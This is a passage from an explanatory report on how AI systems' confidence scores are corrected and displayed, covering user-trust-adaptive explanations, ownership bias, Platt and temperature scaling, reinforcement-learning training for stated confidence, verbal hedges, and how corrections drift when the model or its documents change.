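A teacher could supply the missing feedback with an exercise modelled on the dot experiment. The AI tutor would answer 50 past exam questions and state its confidence in each answer, and students would judge each answer before seeing the key. This would take much longer than nine minutes, because students would have to read each question. It would also give only a rough estimate of the tutor's accuracy. A tutor that is right 80% of the time will usually get between about 69% and 91% of a batch of 50 questions right. None of these studies tried such an exercise with a real tutor.

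### Adapting the display to the user's trust

When users get too little feedback to correct the confidence score themselves, a designer can change what they see. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first posted in 2025), Srinivasan and Thomason tested displays that change with the user's trust. Each person solved 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses.

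One version of the AI was calibrated. Another, which only the laypeople used, was overconfident by about eight percentage points on average. Its stated confidence ranged from 50% to 95%, and it was right 64% of the time.

Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnoses. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

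The researchers therefore tried two kinds of explanation, written in advance by GPT-4o. When trust fell below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. They first tested each kind on its own, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per version.

When people's trust was high, giving them reasons to doubt the AI's answer cut their acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% across the three settings and raised accuracy by 8–20%. But when the overconfident AI gave such reasons with every answer, people did worse at high-trust moments than people who never saw any reasons. They may have stopped reading the reasons closely, much as learners might stop noticing a hedge that appears on every answer.

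At moments of low trust, people rejected right answers 13–31% less often when given the supporting reasons. The gains were largest with the overconfident AI, which also produced the most moments of low trust. After several confident errors, people may discount an AI so heavily that they reject its right answers too, and a display that only lowers confidence would make this worse.

A smaller test used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and science questions. The model's confidence score came from the agreement among ten answers, not from a confidence it stated. Adapting the explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high, and rejection of right answers from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low.

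With the calibrated AI, a ten-second pause before people could decide also helped, reducing overreliance when trust was high. A message claiming that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not help.

The method requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI. In these experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, having just seen the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the reported trust. The comparisons are also imperfect because the explanations may have changed who reached high or low trust, so the groups compared at those moments may have contained different kinds of people.

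High trust can be justified. If a tutor is right 98% of the time, a learner who rates their trust in it at 9 out of 10 has judged it well, and giving them reasons to doubt its answers would mostly cast doubt on correct ones. A designer would do better to compare the user's trust with the tutor's measured accuracy than with a fixed cut-off.

### What three interventions did to right answers

Bo and colleagues compared disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers in a 400-person study, and their results show how much a cautious display can reduce useful reliance. The table gives the percentage of people who followed the AI's advice when their first answer differed from the AI's. For the estimates of chickpeas and jellybeans, any move towards the AI's number counts as following the advice.

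| Display | Logic, good advice | Logic, bad advice | Estimates, good advice | Estimates, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 91 | 85 |
| Disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 91 | 78 |
| Highlighting | 52 | 38 | 93 | 77 |
| Implied answer | 58 | 37 | 67 | 57 |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers clearly reduced the use of bad advice. The drops in the use of good advice could be due to chance. The disclaimer's benefit on these questions (p = 0.04) needs to be replicated, because the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

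The loss is clearest for implied answers in the estimation task, where people were influenced by 28 fewer of every 100 pieces of bad advice, but also by 24 fewer of every 100 pieces of good advice. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the display helps only when less than about 54% of the advice that people disagree with is good. A competent tutor will usually be right when it disagrees with a beginner, so by this measure hiding its answer would do more harm than good.

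A teacher might still prefer the implied answer, because working it out takes effort. In the estimation task, people spent nearly twice as long on implied answers as on plain advice, relative to the time they spent on the question itself. The experiment did not measure whether they learned anything from the implied answers.

Participants in this experiment did not find out which advice was good, so they could adjust only by how the advice seemed to them. On the logic questions, their confidence in their own answers rose more after a wrong decision about the AI's advice than after a right one (p = 0.02, all four displays combined). Growing confidence would therefore be a poor basis for a learner to judge whether a tutor is reliable.

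## Correcting the confidence before it is shown or used

Users who seldom learn whether a system's answers were right cannot work out how far to discount its confidence, so the designer may have to correct it for them. The designer can have the system ask for the confidence in a different way, rescale the number, or use a model trained to state its confidence more accurately. The system can then show the result as a percentage or in words. Most of the evidence comes from short factual and multiple-choice questions, and none of the studies tested a tutor.

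### Asking about the answer as if the user had written it

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of labelled turns, some from the user and some its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose turn contains it. They used six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, they placed the four options, one at a time, in the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

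The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for the six models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested to check for the effect in a commercial model.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is right | 15.8 | 7.6 |
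| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated label, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Flattery would have made the models more confident in the user's answers instead. The prompt wording may explain part of the difference, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

The remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it. After the model answers, the system puts the question and answer in a user turn and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This takes one extra model call and no training. On MMLU, it lowered average ECE from 0.608 to 0.429 for confidence stated as percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for confidence stated as labels. The percentages still differed from actual accuracy by about 43 points on average.

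These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers had assigned the answers in the models' turns, and three out of four were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have reduced ECE. Giving every answer 25% confidence would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the remedy, the average Brier score was 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for labels, so only the labels did better than a constant 25%, and only slightly. When the same models chose their own answers, they were right 73% of the time on average, so an equally large drop in confidence could leave some of them underconfident.

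On three other sets of questions, including school mathematics and a version of MMLU without options, the remedy lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 6 to 15 points. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the remedy also helps confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. In a system that uses retrieval, the second prompt would have to include the passages too, which the study did not test.

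### Rescaling with marked answers

A system that logs its answers can learn what its stated confidence has been worth. Someone marks a sample of the answers right or wrong, and logistic regression then fits a line that turns the stated confidence $c$ into a corrected one, $c'$:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Engineers call this Platt scaling. Li and Steyvers used the same kind of line to describe how people learn to discount a model's stated confidence, but here software finds $b$ and $w$.

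Suppose that answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 70% of the time, and those at 60% were right 50% of the time. The log-odds of these four percentages are 2.197, 0.847, 0.405 and 0, which gives

$$w = \frac{0.847 - 0}{2.197 - 0.405} \approx 0.47 \qquad b = 0 - 0.47 \times 0.405 \approx -0.19$$

| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 70% |
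| 95% | 77% |
| 97% | 81% |
| 99% | 88% |

A program that should accept only answers at least 80% likely to be right therefore has to require a stated confidence of about 97%. The last three rows are extrapolated, since the log in this example contains nothing above 90%. A designer should grade some answers at those levels before relying on those rows. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the software has to replace it with a value just below 100%, such as 99%.

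Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tried this on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each model and question set, Shen fitted the line to 200 marked questions and tested it on the rest. ECE fell in 21 of the 22 combinations, to between 0.015 and 0.116. The table shows four of them.

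| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that fixes $b$ at zero and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't change, and higher confidences stay above 50%. Gemma3-1B was right about a quarter of the time but usually stated a high confidence, so no temperature could lower its confidence enough. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that the best temperature on medical exam questions was about 47.9. This compressed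 stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%, so an 80% threshold would accept no answers.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar contrast on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.568 to 0.302, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008.

### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

As long as $w$ is positive, rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A program that accepts answers using a threshold on the corrected confidence could accept the same answers using a different threshold on the stated confidence. The designer can use rescaling to decide where to put the threshold.

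Gemma3-12B's confidence on the science questions had an AUROC of 0.509, so it was almost useless for finding the 11% of its answers that were wrong, before or after rescaling. None of Shen's 22 combinations had an AUROC above 0.655.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five corrections to the confidence scores of a system that searches when its confidence is low. The scores came from token probabilities, not from the model's stated confidence. They separated right from wrong answers well on two sets of exam questions (AUROC 0.77 to 0.89), but not on a harder set of medical questions (AUROC 0.45 to 0.47). With every correction, the best policy on the harder set was to search for every question, which doesn't require measuring confidence.

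Rescaling also needs enough marked answers to support a threshold. Shen calculated the highest error rate among accepted answers that was consistent with the marked answers at 95% confidence, allowing for the number of thresholds tried. Only three of the 22 combinations had a threshold that kept this rate within a 20% limit, and none had one that kept it within 10%.

A designer who fixes one threshold in advance needs at least 29 accepted answers, all correct, to rule out an error rate of 10% or more. With an error rate of 10%, the chance of 29 correct answers in a row is $0.9^{29}$, just under the 5% allowed for wrongly ruling it out. If the designer chooses among 20 thresholds with the same 5% allowance, the number rises to 57.

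### One correction for different kinds of question

A single line can be right on average and wrong for every user. Suppose a search finds good passages for 80% of queries, and the model answers 90% of those correctly. For the other 20% the passages conflict, and it answers 40% correctly. If the model states 95% every time, the correction will turn 95% into the overall accuracy:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

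The corrected confidence has an ECE of zero, but it is 10 points too low when the passages are good and 40 points too high when they conflict. The table shows the scores for 100 such queries, using the same gain of 1, loss of 4 and 80% threshold as in earlier examples.

| Passages | Queries | Right | Wrong | Points if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 72 | 8 | +40 |
| Conflicting | 20 | 8 | 12 | −40 |

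The pooled 80% is exactly at the threshold, so the program scores zero whether it accepts everything or nothing. With a separate correction for each kind of query, it would accept only the answers based on good passages and score 40.

Real models also need different corrections for different questions. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which means almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) notes that standard corrections depend only on the confidence score, so they cannot account for such differences. One alternative is to group similar cases and fit a line to each group. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested this on code changes and found that its effect varied with the task.

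Each group needs its own marked answers, and the system has to identify which group a query belongs to before it shows the confidence. Joren and colleagues identified the group with a label for whether the passages were sufficient. For an AI tutor, the groups could be topics, but a teacher with 200 marked answers spread evenly over 20 topics would have only ten per topic, too few to fit a reliable line.

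### Training the model to state a better number

Training can improve the ranking as well as the level. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each response ended with an answer and a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. A right answer scored $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one $-p^2$. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the average score is

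$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. With a 40% chance of being right, for example, stating 90% scores −0.09 on average and stating 40% scores 0.16.

The researchers compared this with simpler corrections on 500 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The model answered them without passages. In self-checking, the researchers used a second prompt to ask the model whether its answer was correct, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Adaptive temperature scaling chose a temperature for each response from features such as its length. In supervised training, the model learned to copy a target confidence based on how close each answer was to the correct one.

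| Method | Answers right | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Self-checking | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised training | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Self-checking more than halved the share of wrong answers stated with confidence but hardly changed expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling roughly halved ECE but left most wrong answers with confidence above 50%. Reinforcement learning did best on every measure.

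It is unclear how much better the trained model did, because the paper reports several other ECEs for it. These are 0.049, 0.119 and 0.133, plus 0.164 in one breakdown on questions from the same dataset, where 13.3% of wrong answers had confidence above 50%. Guo and colleagues do not explain the differences, which may come from different training runs or samples of questions. An ECE of 0.164 would be no real improvement on adaptive temperature scaling.

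The temperature figures are also puzzling. Changing the temperature cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so the share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% should have stayed at 88.5%. Rounding may explain some of the difference.

The comparison leaves out Platt scaling, which can move confidence below 50%. If a model is right about a quarter of the time and its confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, Platt scaling would move most of its confidence scores close to 25%. ECE would then be low, and few wrong answers would still have confidence above 50%. Those two measures therefore cannot show that training is better than a good rescaling.

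The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is stronger evidence. Before training, the model's confidence averaged about 93% on right answers and 84% on wrong ones, a gap of 9 points. After training, the gap ranged from 16 to 36 points across five datasets. Guo and colleagues also had the models answer 500 questions repeatedly. On questions where the untrained model stated at least 70% confidence, 24% of its attempts were right. The trained model got 78% right at that level, but stated that much confidence on only 62 of the 500 questions. On the 182 questions where it stated between 50% and 70%, only 38% of its attempts were right, so a designer might still need to rescale its confidence.

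The trained confidence also seemed to help a system decide when to search. On 2,500 questions, the system answered 41.6% correctly and searched for 48.1% of them. The untrained model answered 25.9% correctly without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. Part of this gain probably comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to search. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 52.4% even though the system searched for only a quarter of the questions. Searching could account for that whole rise only if nearly every search turned a wrong answer into a right one.

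Guo and colleagues trained the model without passages, so their results do not show whether its confidence would fall when passages conflict. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to address that problem directly but only partly solved it.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker wherever its reasoning seemed doubtful. Their averages over six datasets imply that the marker appeared in about 82% of wrong responses, up from 46% before training, but also in 36% of right ones, up from 3%. By Bayes' rule, a marker from the trained model multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by about 2.3, compared with about 14 for the untrained model. The trained marker is probably more useful for deciding when to search, because it misses fewer errors and an unnecessary search does little harm. But if a tutor turned the markers into hedges, it would hedge more than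 a third of the trained model's right answers.

### Turning the number into words

A tutor that talks with a learner may need to express its confidence in a sentence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, present a way to choose wording that matches a corrected confidence. "Retrieval" here means looking up phrases such as "probably" in a prepared list, not searching documents. The system works as follows:

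1. It estimates the confidence in an answer from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 answers to the same question.
2. It corrects this estimate with a log-odds line fitted to marked answers.
3. It looks up the five phrases whose perceived confidence is closest to the corrected value.
4. A language model rewrites the answer, using those phrases as a guide.

To build the list, the researchers had a language model put each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "It rains tomorrow". Three small models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, three times each. The list records both the average rating and the spread, because readers interpret the same phrase differently.

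Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five models on MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 is the closest to retrieval, because each question comes with a paragraph of text. They fitted the line to 30% of each set and measured the confidence that the wording conveyed on the rest. ECE fell by 38% to 59% on average, depending on the questions and on how the system estimated confidence. When they fitted the line to a different set of questions, ECE still fell every time, by 12% to 62%. A line fitted to one set can help on another because the models were overconfident on all three, so the correction at least moves confidence in the right direction.

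Simply telling the models to hedge when unsure worked less well. Giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list of phrases also worked less well, and its wording matched that confidence less closely.

No people read the rewritten answers in this test. The three models that had rated the phrases for the list also judged the results, so if they misread a phrase, the mistake would count as a success. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings on a separate collection of statements. People may still react differently to phrases that sound equally unsure, as they did to first-person and impersonal hedges in the medical search experiment. The study by Steyvers and colleagues, which did use human readers, supports the general idea of matching wording to a probability.

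Words are also less precise than numbers. A learner with an 80% threshold cannot tell from "probably" whether the tutor means 75% or 85%.

### When the model or the documents change

A correction reflects how one model performed with one set of documents and user questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on the distribution of questions, and *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which calibration commonly worsened when the data changed. None of these papers studied a system before and after an update.

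Shen's results suggest that a confidence correction fitted to one model could be wrong for its replacement. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model, large or small, while accuracy varied widely. On TruthfulQA, Gemma3-4B was right 41.2% of the time and Gemma3-12B 67.1%. If a designer replaced the smaller model with the larger one but kept the old correction, the displayed confidence would probably be about 26 points too low on average. The designer could not detect this error from the stated confidence alone.

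New documents can instead make the displayed confidence too high. In the invented example, suppose an update adds new versions of many pages without removing the old ones, and the share of queries with conflicting passages rises from 20% to 50%. Accuracy falls to 65%, but the system still shows 80% confidence.

Changing the prompt has a similar effect. Suppose a designer who uses the line from the worked example starts presenting the model's answers as the user's. The model might then state 72% where it used to state 90%. The old line would lower that 72% to 56%, although these answers are right 70% of the time. The designer has to refit the line each time the system changes how it asks for confidence.

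The designer can catch such errors by marking a random sample of answers after each update. If answers shown with 80% confidence really are right 80% of the time, a sample of 100 of them will usually give a figure between 72% and 88%. A sample of that size is enough to notice a fall to 65%, but noticing a fall to 75% would take several hundred answers.

### When users discount a corrected number

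A correction can also mislead users who have already learned to adjust the stated confidence themselves. Suppose a learner knows from experience that when a tutor states 90% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. The designer then applies the correction from the worked example, so the tutor shows 70% for the same answers. If she keeps discounting as before, she will take 70% to mean 55%.

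This could greatly change which answers she checks. If she accepts only answers that she thinks are at least 80% likely to be right, the tutor now has to show about 97% before she accepts one. The model would have to state more than 99.9% for the corrected figure to reach 97%. A model that states whole percentages up to 99% could never do that, so she would check every answer, including those that are 88% likely to be right.

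No study here tested whether people discount a confidence number that has already been corrected. It is plausible, because people in the study by Sun and colleagues partly discounted the model's confidence without being told to. A learner with an answer key might soon notice that the numbers had changed, but a user who gets little feedback might go on discounting them for much longer.

The designer can reduce the risk by announcing the change and explaining the new number with past results, such as "of 100 answers marked 70%, about 70 were right". Raising the displayed confidence to offset users' habit of discounting it would be a mistake, because new users have not learned to discount it and may even read 70% as a higher number, as people did at the start of the dot experiment.
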